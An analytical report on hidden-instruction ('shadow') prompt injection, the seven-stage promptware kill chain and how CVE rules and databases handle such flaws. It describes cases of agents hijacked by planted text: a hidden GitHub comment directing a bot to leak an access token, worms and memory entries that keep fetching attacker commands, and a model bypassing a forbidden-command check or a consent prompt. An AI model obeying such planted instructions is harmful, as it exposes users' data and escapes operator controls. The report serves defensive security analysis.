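| Disguised jailbreak typed by the user | No | Probably | Yes |

If shadow prompting means hiding an instruction from a filter, a typed jailbreak counts, but an instruction in white text may not. If it means hiding the instruction from the developer, almost every direct injection counts too. Only hiding it from the user matches what most people would understand by "shadow", and even that definition needs to be more exact.

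Chang and colleagues judge visibility relative to a stated way of viewing the content, including any assistive technology, and not by whether a particular person noticed it. For example, an image's text description may be hidden from someone looking at the page but available to someone using a screen reader. An encoded instruction printed on the page counts as visible, because in their taxonomy whether text can be understood is a separate property.

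Five of the six real attacks they examine would fail this test because the text was visible, although they chose the cases for variety, so the proportion can't be generalized to other attacks. In one of the five, an attacker wrote a public report of a software problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a user asked an agent to deal with the report, its text led the agent to publish information from the user's private projects. PurpleSec lists such tickets among the places where shadow prompts hide, but anyone who opened the report could have read the instruction.

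### The case for a separate name

In July 2026 someone filed a bug report with the project behind Google's Gemini command-line tool. On screen it looked like an ordinary crash report, but its source also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub never displays. The comment told the AI agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) presents this as a case in which the maintainer and the agent read two different documents.

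Concealment defeats human review, but it also lets software check for a mismatch between what a document displays and what the model receives. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, describes an existing detector, PhantomLint, that looks for this mismatch. This mismatch is more informative than the one PurpleSec looks for, which is between the user's message and the model's whole input.

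Nakibly and Babo's search shows why a detector might look for concealment. They first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, including many discussions of prompt injection. They then searched for hidden text regardless of wording, and found 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents in about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. When they replayed the attacks among these messages on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing HTML comments from the input stopped all compliance, but would not have stopped the same instructions in visible text.

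But only 43 of the 2,281 messages were attacks. About two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and most of the others restricted what agents could do or set the style of an AI reviewer's comments. Removing every HTML comment would also delete these legitimate messages. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Looking for hidden text is a useful way to find possible attacks, but someone still has to work out who wrote the text and whose agent it was meant for.

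Hidden instructions on the wider web also serve mixed purposes. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,400 injections, roughly 70% of which were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. The sites' own operators had placed 78% of them. Many told data-collecting bots not to reuse personal information or asked visiting bots to reveal themselves. A class of all hidden instructions would group these with attempts to steal passwords.

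### The case against

Suppose two versions of a web page contain the same instruction, one in black text and the other in white. Software that extracts only the text gives the model identical input in both cases, so if the model obeys, its failure can't depend on the colour. As with every prompt injection, the root cause is that the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers limited support from a model's internal activity. It compares blunt commands with "stealthy" ones wrapped in a story or role-play. The two kinds produced different activity from the start. But when the activity at a late layer was replaced with an average from cases in which the model had resisted a blunt command, the outcome changed for 96.5% of the stealthy attacks. This suggests that both kinds depend on the same late stage of processing.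 However, wrapping a command in a story is different from hiding it in invisible text, and the result did not fully extend to indirect injection, where an average from resisted indirect attacks did no better than a random change of the same size.

Some forms of concealment change what the model receives and can weaken an attack. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), instructions blended into a picture pixel by pixel were imperceptible to people but succeeded at most 10% of the time. In another of the study's tests, large purple lettering succeeded in 303 of 800 attempts, or 38%. For web pages, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed up to 8% of injections when they received a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Models may therefore resist hidden text more easily when it arrives with its markup. These differences in success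 rate don't require a different explanation of why the attacks work.

Shadow prompting clearly has only one of the four possible differences, in the defences against it. Only review and detection differ, since a rule that stops an agent from emailing strangers works equally well against hidden and visible instructions. This justifies recording concealment as a property of an attack, but not treating shadow prompting as a separate class. It is still unclear how much concealment matters in practice. When Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 test cases to change three other properties, the success rate against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna rose from zero to 17.5%, but they did not run the same comparison for hidden and visible text.

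### Promptware and its seven stages

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to divide the subject. It defines promptware as prompts engineered to behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. A kill chain models an attack as a series of stages, and the paper's version has seven. The paper applies it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below counts how many of these cases reached each stage, according to the paper's table of cases.

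| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's prompt enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak makes the model do something it would otherwise refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model look for files, tools and other targets | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives in memory or in material the system may retrieve again | 17 |
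| Command and control | The hijacked assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money | 36 |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, and Brodt and colleagues describe the chain as a tool for thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in 2024, reached five of the stages. It entered an AI email assistant through a message, used role-play to overcome the model's restrictions, stayed in the mailbox, copied itself into outgoing emails and leaked data. Another attack demonstrated that year saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, which gave the attacker continuing control.

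Brodt and colleagues treat evasion as possible at several stages of an attack, so promptware can be hidden or visible. Their table mentions hidden text at the point of entry in only two cases, and both attacks reached just two stages. Promptware has the same root cause as other prompt injections. Its defences and consequences give it a stronger claim than shadow prompting to be a separate class, because each stage suggests a place to intervene. For example, asking the user to confirm changes to memory can prevent persistence, and running code in an isolated environment limits the final damage.

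The paper's main finding is that at least 21 of the 36 cases crossed four or more stages. Its totals add up to 22, with 13 cases at four stages and nine at five. The figure in the introduction is "at least fifteen", which matches the count for 2025 and 2026 alone. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion that long attack chains are possible against real products.

The choice of cases matters more. Brodt and colleagues call them "prominent", and new or elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent, so the sample can't show what share of all attacks cross four stages. The number of cases with at least four stages rose from 0 of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the baseline is only three cases. Researchers may also have moved on to more complicated demonstrations once simple ones were no longer new. In Khodayari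 and colleagues' much larger collection from the web, only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or system prompts, although attacks aimed at particular companies might not appear on public web pages.

The stage counts also depend on judgement. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that a single email could exploit, including privilege escalation. McHugh classifies it mainly as "capability abuse", because Copilot already had access to the data and the attacker did not need to overcome a refusal. Without that stage, EchoLeak would have three. Persistence is also defined broadly enough to include a malicious email that sits in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it. An email attack can therefore reach four stages without the attacker doing anything after sending the message.

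An attack's stages can also span several companies' products. In the IdentityMesh demonstration, instructions in a GitHub issue led Perplexity's Comet browser to expose private emails from Gmail. "Promptware" reasonably describes the whole attack, but it doesn't identify which of the three products, if any, contains the vulnerability.

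## How the CVE rules apply to hidden-instruction attacks

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign CVE IDs, must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. In the rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability use SHOULD, so two CNAs can both comply and still disagree. Minutes of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, describe a dispute in which one CNA did not at first regard an issue as a vulnerability and another CNA published a record for it.

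Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to base an assignment decision solely on the type of technology, and its examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the Program's podcast We Speak CVE, describes assignment as "technology neutral". A CNA therefore can't refuse or assign an ID just because a flaw is in an AI system. A report about hidden instructions has to pass the same tests as a report about SQL injection.

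### From a report to a CVE ID

The rulebook is not a flow chart, but a CNA can work through the relevant rules in order:

| Question for the CNA | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product have a weakness that someone can exploit? | 4.1 (definition) | If not, there is no vulnerability |
| Does it have a security impact? | 4.1.2 | If not, it SHOULD NOT count |
| Does the attack only get past a defence that is imperfect by nature? | 4.1.6 | If so, it normally SHOULD NOT count |
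| Could someone fix it without fixing a related issue? | 4.1.9 and 4.2.11 | If so, it SHOULD have its own ID |
| Do several products contain the same vulnerable code? | 4.2.13 | If so, they MUST share one ID |
| Does the flaw come from using another product's functionality? | 4.2.14 | The number of IDs depends on whether a secure way of using it exists |
| Is the CNA still unsure after a reasonable effort? | 4.4.3 | If so, it SHOULD assign an ID |

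The CVE definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The rules are unclear on whether the second part restates the first or widens it. The difference hardly matters for SQL injection, but a model that follows a hidden instruction may violate an unwritten expectation without exposing or damaging any stored data.

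Rule 4.1.2 gives examples of a security impact: an attacker gains access, a target becomes less available, or someone violates a security policy in another way. An agent that forwards private email to a stranger clearly meets this test, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong supplier may not.

The rule on imperfect defences has changed in a way that affects products sold to stop prompt injection. Rule 4.1.7 in version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised CNAs not to count detection bypasses as vulnerabilities. Its example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A product that missed white text after its vendor promised to catch it might have qualified. The current rule, 4.1.6, drops that example and also covers techniques that make flaws harder to exploit. Its new examples of exceptions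 are a fundamentally ineffective technique and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation. Under this rule, an attacker who rewords an instruction until a filter misses it has normally not found a vulnerability.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, had a flaw that fits the exception for faulty implementation. One tool was supposed to ask a person for consent before running Python code. According to the record that GCVE reproduces, a crafted prompt could turn off the consent request by passing a setting through another tool. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The flaw was in the code that enforced consent, so the fix did not depend on recognising malicious prompts.

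Even if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, that alone would not keep an attack out of CVE. Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs SHOULD assign IDs whether or not a fix is available. However, the record must identify at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, unless the CNA cannot yet determine the cause.

Under the CVE rules, a CNA SHOULD assign a single ID if it can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, but different IDs if it can't tell whether several products share the vulnerable code. Both uncertainties are likely to arise with language models, because many products use the same model and the rules do not specify whether a model's parameters count as code.

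### A GitLab flaw, a skewed summary and a shared jailbreak

CVE-2026-96893, a flaw in the Enterprise Edition of GitLab, a software development platform, passes every test. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause it to run commands that GitLab attributed to other users. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, the earliest starting at 19.1, and customers could fix the flaw by upgrading to 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2.

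According to the record, the attack was possible because GitLab's software failed to neutralise "special elements" when it built the context for the AI conversation. The record does not describe these elements, but they may be characters that mark where one part of the context ends. GitLab, like Langroid's maker, could correct its own code without changing the model. The record also does not specify whether the other users could have seen the crafted content, so the attack may not have been shadow prompting. Concealment makes no difference under the CVE rules.

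GitLab is the CNA for its own products, and one of its employees found the flaw. The company reserved the ID on 23 September 2026 and published the record, which lists no exploitation, on 13 October. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs SHOULD agree when a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, so GitLab's decision is unlikely to cause a dispute.

The procedure also works when the attacker has no account and can attack only through a web page. MoviePilot, an open-source program, passed untrusted content to a model that could run commands on the host computer. Instructions in a web page, a search result or a torrent's metadata could make the model run whatever the attacker wanted. MoviePilot checked commands against a list of forbidden ones, but the model could bypass the check by setting an option called "confirm_dangerous" to true. VulnCheck, a security company that is also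 a CNA, published CVE-2026-77931 for this flaw in October 2026. The record lists every version up to 3.1.5 as affected and names no fixed version.

A misleading summary is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier's proposal contains a hidden instruction to describe the price as excellent, but this time the office assistant has no tools. At worst, it gives the employee a false account of the offer. The supplier gains no access, and the original proposal is unchanged.

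A CNA could still argue that the attack harms integrity, because an outsider has altered information that the employee relies on, and that users implicitly expect the assistant to summarize a document without following its author's instructions. Another CNA could reply that summaries contain mistakes anyway and that the maker never promised to prevent this one. The argument for a CVE record would be much stronger if the maker's documentation said that the assistant does not take instructions from documents, because the attack would then violate an explicit policy.

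This doubt does not arise when the same technique exposes data. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* describes an attack on GitLab Duo, the platform's AI assistant. Hidden instructions in comments on proposed code changes could make the assistant reveal confidential content from private issues, which is a loss of confidentiality regardless of how a CNA treats false summaries.

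If the CNA in the summary case remains unsure, rule 4.4.3 favours assigning an ID. The CNA would then have to describe the flaw. "The assistant passes white text to the model" would make a more useful record than "The model can follow instructions in a document". With the first description, the maker could correct the flaw by removing hidden text or working from an image of the page, although the record would not cover the same instruction in black text. The second description would apply to almost every summariser on the market, so a customer couldn't use it to choose a safer version.

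Jailbreaks that work on many models are usually not shadow prompting, because the user types them, although an attacker can also put one in a hidden instruction. If a jailbreak only makes a model write something its provider forbids, the attacker has not necessarily gained access to a system or to anyone's data. The text could still be dangerous, for example if it explained how to make a weapon. But CVE covers technical cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and a provider's content policy is not obviously a security policy.

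Rule 4.1.6 gives a CNA another reason to refuse to assign an ID. Safety training makes a model less likely to produce forbidden content but does not eliminate the risk, so a CNA could treat the training as an inherently imperfect defence. This reading is a stretch, because the rule is about detection and exploit mitigation and does not mention safety training. A jailbreak that makes a company's assistant disclose another customer's records would be a stronger candidate for an ID, because the assistant has broken an access rule. Even so, the CNA might decide that the flaw is in the application that gave the model those records.

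If a jailbreak did count as a vulnerability, models from different companies would probably get separate CVE IDs, even if the same text worked on all of them. Rule 4.2.13 requires a shared ID when products are vulnerable because they contain the same vulnerable code. These models have different parameters, and each company can retrain its own model without waiting for the others.

The summary and the jailbreak are difficult cases because their security impact is doubtful and a CNA may be unable to tie the flaw to one product that someone can fix. Both problems can occur in ordinary software, but they are more common with language models because a model can cause harm through misleading or forbidden text alone, and the same model may serve many products.

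### Is the flaw in the model or the application?

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE IDs should generally go to applications and frameworks (software for loading and running models), not to models. It divides most proposals for model CVEs into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. NVIDIA would assign IDs for the software flaws, but thinks that supply-chain controls are usually better for tampering and that application developers should design around the statistical behaviour.

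NVIDIA proposes two tests for an exception. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The problem must be unique to that model, so that a CVE ID would help people find and correct it. NVIDIA believes almost no case passes either test. When a jailbreak succeeds, for example, the model is applying its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with an application that does not detect or limit hostile requests. An ID that only restated that models are open to such attacks would clutter the database.

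GitLab's records give this position some support. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026) reproduces an August record of a flaw that could have let a user with developer permissions run arbitrary commands in GitLab's automated build-and-test environment. The stated cause was that a Claude agent processed configuration from a source the user controlled. The record lists GitLab as the affected product and does not list Anthropic's model. This makes sense because GitLab chose where the agent got its configuration and could change it.

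A CNA can also attribute the flaw to a service that passes text to other companies' agents. Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents, let people add custom instructions. An attacker could use those instructions to make a connected agent steal credentials and delete files when it made a routine request. VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-75130 to Context7, although the harm happened through agents that other companies may have built. Fixing Context7 would protect all of these agents from this attack route without changing their models.

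NVIDIA argues that the model is working as designed, but that does not rule out a vulnerability. Insecure default settings also work as designed, and under rule 4.1.3 CNAs SHOULD determine them to be vulnerabilities. NVIDIA summarises the CVE definition as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits the part about behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, which would most naturally cover a model that follows instructions from an unauthorised person.

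NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the fault is in the application that sends it unsafe commands. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* states that a model often has no way to tell which parts of a prompt are malicious. An application developer can't correct this and can only limit the damage.

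The main objection to NVIDIA's position is that if the flaw is in a model that thousands of applications use, there may be no single application to fix. Rule 4.2.14 deals with a similar problem in ordinary software, where a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely MUST get its own ID. If there is no secure way, one ID MUST cover them all. If the CNA is uncertain, it SHOULD assign different IDs.

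An agent that can send email usually has a secure option, such as the block on new addresses that would protect the office assistant. Each developer who leaves out such a limit has made a correctable mistake, so NVIDIA's approach and rule 4.2.14 lead to the same result. This reasoning applies to many of the most damaging attacks, because they depend on what the application allows the model to do.

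Limiting a summariser's tools can't stop hidden instructions from skewing its summary. If a CNA accepted that a skewed summary has a security impact, rule 4.2.14 would support assigning a single ID, and the model would be the obvious product to list. NVIDIA could reasonably argue that nobody could do much with that record, but the rules don't require a fix to be available before an ID is assigned.

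Some weaknesses to hidden instructions affect only certain models, as the peer-review experiments and Gray Swan's competition both showed. A CVE record could help a company decide when to upgrade if it listed which versions obey text encoded in a particular way and which later version does not. A record showing only that a model is vulnerable to prompt injection would add little to CWE-1427.

Rule 4.1.10 makes a final decision harder. Under this rule, conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination SHOULD count as one vulnerability. An injection that sends private email needs both a model that obeys it and an application that lets the model send the message, yet two different companies could each stop the attack by fixing their own part. A CNA could reasonably assign one ID to the application and leave the model out, as GitLab did, but it would be choosing the application because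 a fix there is more practical, even though the model is also a cause.

NVIDIA makes an exception for backdoors that an attacker implants by poisoning the training data. It accepts that a CVE ID may be justified because the resulting parameters are a distinct file that people can track, but it thinks checking the origin of data and models will often work better. Rule 4.1.8 similarly allows CNAs to treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability. A copy of a model altered to include a ShadowCoT backdoor could qualify, as could an application distributed with a poisoned system prompt.

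Under this exception, a file of parameters can be the affected product, which weakens NVIDIA's general position. The file qualifies because the defect is reproducible and belongs to that particular file. An accidental defect could meet the same conditions, and a company using the model would still have to replace it. The CVE definition does not require the weakness to be deliberate. NVIDIA's approach is therefore a good default for agents, but it should not prevent a CNA from listing a model whose defect is specific and reproducible.

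### What OpenAI leaves out

CNAs also set policies for their own products, and OpenAI (2025) published a restrictive one on 20 November. OpenAI assigns CVE IDs to security issues that outsiders report in its products, if the issues could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, distributed software or data. The policy excludes what the company calls AI model safety vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to report them through other channels.

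The policy does not mention prompt injection by name. A hidden instruction that made ChatGPT reveal a user's private data seems to be in scope, because it compromises confidentiality. But OpenAI says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", and ChatGPT's models run on its servers. The same attack would have a better chance of getting an ID if the flaw were in a program that users install. Users might then have to update the program themselves, which is one of the situations the policy covers.

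When OpenAI corrects a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and a scanner has no version to look for. Under rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs SHOULD disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if other people need to act or assess their risk, or if it could cause significant harm. Customers may not need to act on a flaw that OpenAI has already corrected, but they might still want to know whether it exposed their data before the fix.

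Other large providers do publish such records. Notes from the CVE Board (2024) mention Google's plan to issue CVEs for cloud vulnerabilities that need no action from users, modelled on a programme Microsoft began in June 2024. The CVE format has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and rule 4.2.3 includes cloud technology among its examples. OpenAI would seem to break that rule if it refused an ID only because a flaw was on its servers, although the word "generally" allows the company to consider individual cases.

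OpenAI also limits IDs to exploitable issues that it considers important. But under the CVE Program's guidance for organisations that use AI to find vulnerabilities, any public disclosure that meets the assignment criteria should receive an ID, regardless of severity. The two documents don't directly conflict, because OpenAI's policy concerns reports about its own products, but they reflect different ideas of what the catalogue is for.

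When a flaw is already public, OpenAI gets the first opportunity to assign an ID because it is the CNA with the most appropriate scope. If it declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees other CNAs) MUST decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it MUST direct another CNA to assign the ID. The excluded jailbreaks would still have to pass the test for security impact. A researcher with evidence of a data leak on OpenAI's servers would have a much better case for an ID.

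### The unfinished guidance on AI

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on these questions since 2024. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the CVE AI Working Group to August of that year. By the Board's meeting on 11 December, the group had grown to 30 members and had written a survey to find out what people considered "CVE-able". At that meeting, one Board member called for urgent work on "guardrails", meaning limits on when AI problems should get CVE IDs, and warned that without them outside organisations might decide the scope of CVE in AI and produce inconsistent results.

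On 8 January, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the working group was drafting a document on the Program's position. The Board planned to use it to guide CNAs once its members had agreed on the contents. It also wanted to publish blog posts in the meantime so that formal guidance would not surprise the community.

Two weeks later the working group reported the results of a survey that asked members for their views on CVE assignment and the specific cases in which they would assign an ID. Notes from the CVE Board (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The notes contain no figures and do not list the cases, so they show that people who know the system well disagreed, but not where they disagreed. The group was also trying to agree on terms, including the differences between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters. These distinctions matter because a CNA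 has to decide which of them is the affected product.

By 1 October the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the draft focused on prompt injection and model deserialization bugs. Deserialization bugs occur when software loads a model file unsafely, which can let malicious code in the file run. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, but "most" leaves room for exceptions.

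The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They also broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website, which could be more useful than further definitions. A case study of a skewed summary, with a decision and the reasons for it, would answer a question that the rules currently leave to each CNA.

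There is no clear sign that the playbook had been published as of October 2026, although the Program may have released it in a form that is hard to find, so its final contents are unknown. The revision history of the CNA rules lists no AI-specific changes in versions 4.1.0 or 4.2.0. On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on using AI to find software vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered. The forum's notes do not mention the playbook. Some participants listed prompt attacks among the new risks, and many described a heavier workload, including determining whether reports qualify for a CVE ID.

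CNAs could begin to treat more hidden-instruction attacks as vulnerabilities even without a new rule for AI. Rule 4.1.13 allows them to recognise new kinds of vulnerability when technology or attitudes change. One of its examples is the use of protocols that send data as plain text. This was once normal practice, but a CNA can now record it as a vulnerability. Letting an agent send email immediately after reading a stranger's document may come to be treated the same way. If a consensus develops on such cases, rule 4.4.4 requires the Program to consider updating its guidance.

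## What the databases contain and what they leave out

The CVE rules can cover many hidden-instruction attacks, but a record exists only if somebody reports the flaw and a CNA accepts the report. The obvious place to look for such records is under CWE-1427, the weakness entry for prompt injection. GCVE listed 19 CVE records under it in mid-October 2026 and 29 a month later.

### What CWE-1427 covers

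The entry's full name is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralization is CWE's word for making outside input harmless before a program uses it. The entry is a child of CWE-77, command injection, so CWE classifies prompt injection as a special case of a much older weakness.

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CWE added it to the catalogue in version 4.16. Parts of it came from two proposals other contributors made in 2023. CWE still marks the entry "Incomplete", although CNAs may use it.

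The guidance on when to use the label is narrower than the description. Under the description, any outside source, such as Wikipedia, is potentially malicious if it may contain untrusted data, so the label would cover most shadow prompting. Under the guidance, however, CNAs might need a different entry if the main problem is that the product built its prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The guidance makes a similar exception for jailbreaking. A CNA following this advice could file a hidden-instruction flaw under another weakness, but the guidance doesn't specify which. One candidate is CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, used both labels in a November record for an open-source program called DeepSeek-Reasonix.

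Other CNAs use CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. At least eight of the ten records that joined the list after mid-October were new publications:

| Product | How the attacker's text gets in | Record published | Fixed version listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangAlpha | Web content that the agent retrieves | 20 October | None |
| Vibe-Trading | Documents or web pages that the agent processes | 21 October | 0.1.7 |
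| Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt | 28 October | 0.8.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | A function called discoverDocs | 6 November | 2.53.0 |
| EasyIO Neo installer | Not described | 6 November | None |
| Lavish | A website that the user visits while Lavish is running | 6 November | 0.1.43 |
| Vikunja veans | Project titles and task descriptions | 8 November | 2.7.1 |
| OpsTree REMS | Chat messages from a logged-in user | 11 November | None |

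LangAlpha and Vibe-Trading are close to the standard case of shadow prompting. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page, and the agent that retrieves the page runs commands without asking for approval. Vikunja veans placed project titles verbatim in the text that a coding agent treats as authoritative instructions, so a colleague with permission to edit a project could instruct another developer's agent.

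The REMS flaw is a direct injection. The attacker types into the chat and persuades the assistant to reveal its system prompt, and no instruction is hidden from the user. The EasyIO record, from the building-equipment maker Johnson Controls, describes search order hijacking, in which an attacker plants a file where a program will load it by mistake. Nothing in the description except the name of the weakness involves a language model, so that label is probably wrong.

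### Why the count doesn't measure attacks

Each CVE record covers one flaw, however often attackers exploit it. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages would never lead to a record, because they don't depend on a defect in one identifiable product. A flaw can also have a record before anyone exploits it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program, adds an assessment of exploitation to many records. Among the ten highest-numbered records on GCVE's November list, CISA noted demonstration exploits for four and active exploitation for none.

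The count also depends on the work of a few people. VulnCheck published four of the eight records in the table, and the LangAlpha record and the earlier MoviePilot record credit the same three researchers. If those three had worked on something else that autumn, the table would have fewer records even though the products would be just as vulnerable.

The rise from 19 to 29 partly reflects when records were published and how flaws were labeled. The Vibe-Trading flaw became public on 29 July, but VulnCheck published its record of the flaw 84 days later. Prompt-injection flaws recorded before CWE-1427 existed will appear under it only if someone relabels them. The list is a useful set of examples, including some real shadow prompting, but its size and growth are weak evidence of how common the attacks are.

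### Context7 and EchoLeak

CVE-2026-75130, the record for the documentation service Context7, is an example of a hidden instruction that fits the CVE format. Context7 delivered its custom instructions to coding agents without sanitizing them, so an attacker who poisoned them only had to wait for a developer's agent to look up a library.

The developer in this attack makes a routine request and has no particular reason to inspect everything the tool returns. This makes the attack shadow prompting, although the record uses the term "prompt injection". Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security found the flaw, which became public on 5 March 2026. VulnCheck did not publish the record until 18 August, so a company that relied on CVE data alone would have had no warning for more than five months. The record named the product and the affected versions, everything up to 2.1.2, but listed no fixed release.

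EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the ID CVE-2025-32711. Copilot is a hosted service, so a company can't scan its computers for a vulnerable version the way it could with Context7. The ID still makes clear that people who classify the attack differently, such as Brodt et al. and McHugh, are discussing the same flaw.

EchoLeak received a CVE record even though it used indirect injection and affected a service hosted on the vendor's own servers. Whether a similar flaw in another assistant would get one depends on the vendor. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't reserve CVE IDs for server-side issues. A customer who compared two assistants by counting their CVE records might therefore prefer the one whose maker disclosed less.

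### How many CVE records involve AI

Searching by weakness label misses any relevant record that has a different label. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, avoided this problem by classifying the records themselves, using a system of AI agents on about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The categories were non-AI, AI supply chain (conventional flaws in the software used to build and run AI) and adversarial AI (attacks on models). The system then sorted the adversarial AI records further with a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

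About 1.57% of the records involved AI, which would be roughly 2,000. Two thirds of these were supply-chain flaws (1.05% of all records) and one third were adversarial (0.52%, or about 670 records). The adversarial category includes other attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data, so hidden instructions must account for less than 0.52% of all records. Disclosures with adversarial implications began to increase in 2024.

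Small classification errors could change these figures a great deal. About 126,000 records were unrelated to AI. If the system had wrongly put just 0.5% of them in the adversarial category, those errors would account for about 630 records, almost the entire total. The split between the two AI categories is also uncertain, because some flaws belong in both. In Langroid, for example, a prompt injection could make the model write harmful SQL, which an ordinary component then ran. Whether that counts as an attack on a model or a conventional flaw may depend on which part of the problem the CNA emphasised. Maugeri recommends using full advisories and other sources alongside the CVE text, and calls for more detailed write-ups.

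His broad finding is still plausible. For most of the period, few products gave language models access to tools, and the CVE Program had always dealt mainly with defects in code. The low share of adversarial records reflects what people built and what they chose to report, as well as how vulnerable the models were.

### What the labels on GitHub's advisories miss

In a smaller study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) checked the records by hand. They searched GitHub's security advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 software packages. After reading about all 133, they excluded 33 packages that had little to do with language models. That left 260 advisories, from which they drew a random sample of 100.

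The weakness labels on the 295 advisories were familiar. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Cross-site scripting, path traversal and SQL injection were also in the top ten. Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of new kinds of coding flaw specific to language models.

Two of the researchers then independently labelled the sample of 100 advisories with a different scheme, the 2025 list of top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. They could give an advisory more than one label. Their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. The last column of the table below gives the CWE label that most often accompanied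 each risk.

| OWASP risk | Advisories (of 100) | Most frequent CWE label |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | No label more than three times |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Resource allocation without limits (5) |
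| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |

"Excessive agency" means that a model has more autonomy or permissions than it should. In ten advisories it occurred together with prompt injection, and in seven of those the software also failed to check the model's output. Hidden instructions often exploit this combination by changing what the model passes to a tool, which then runs the unchecked text as a command. The advisory may then be labeled only as command injection, which describes just the last step.

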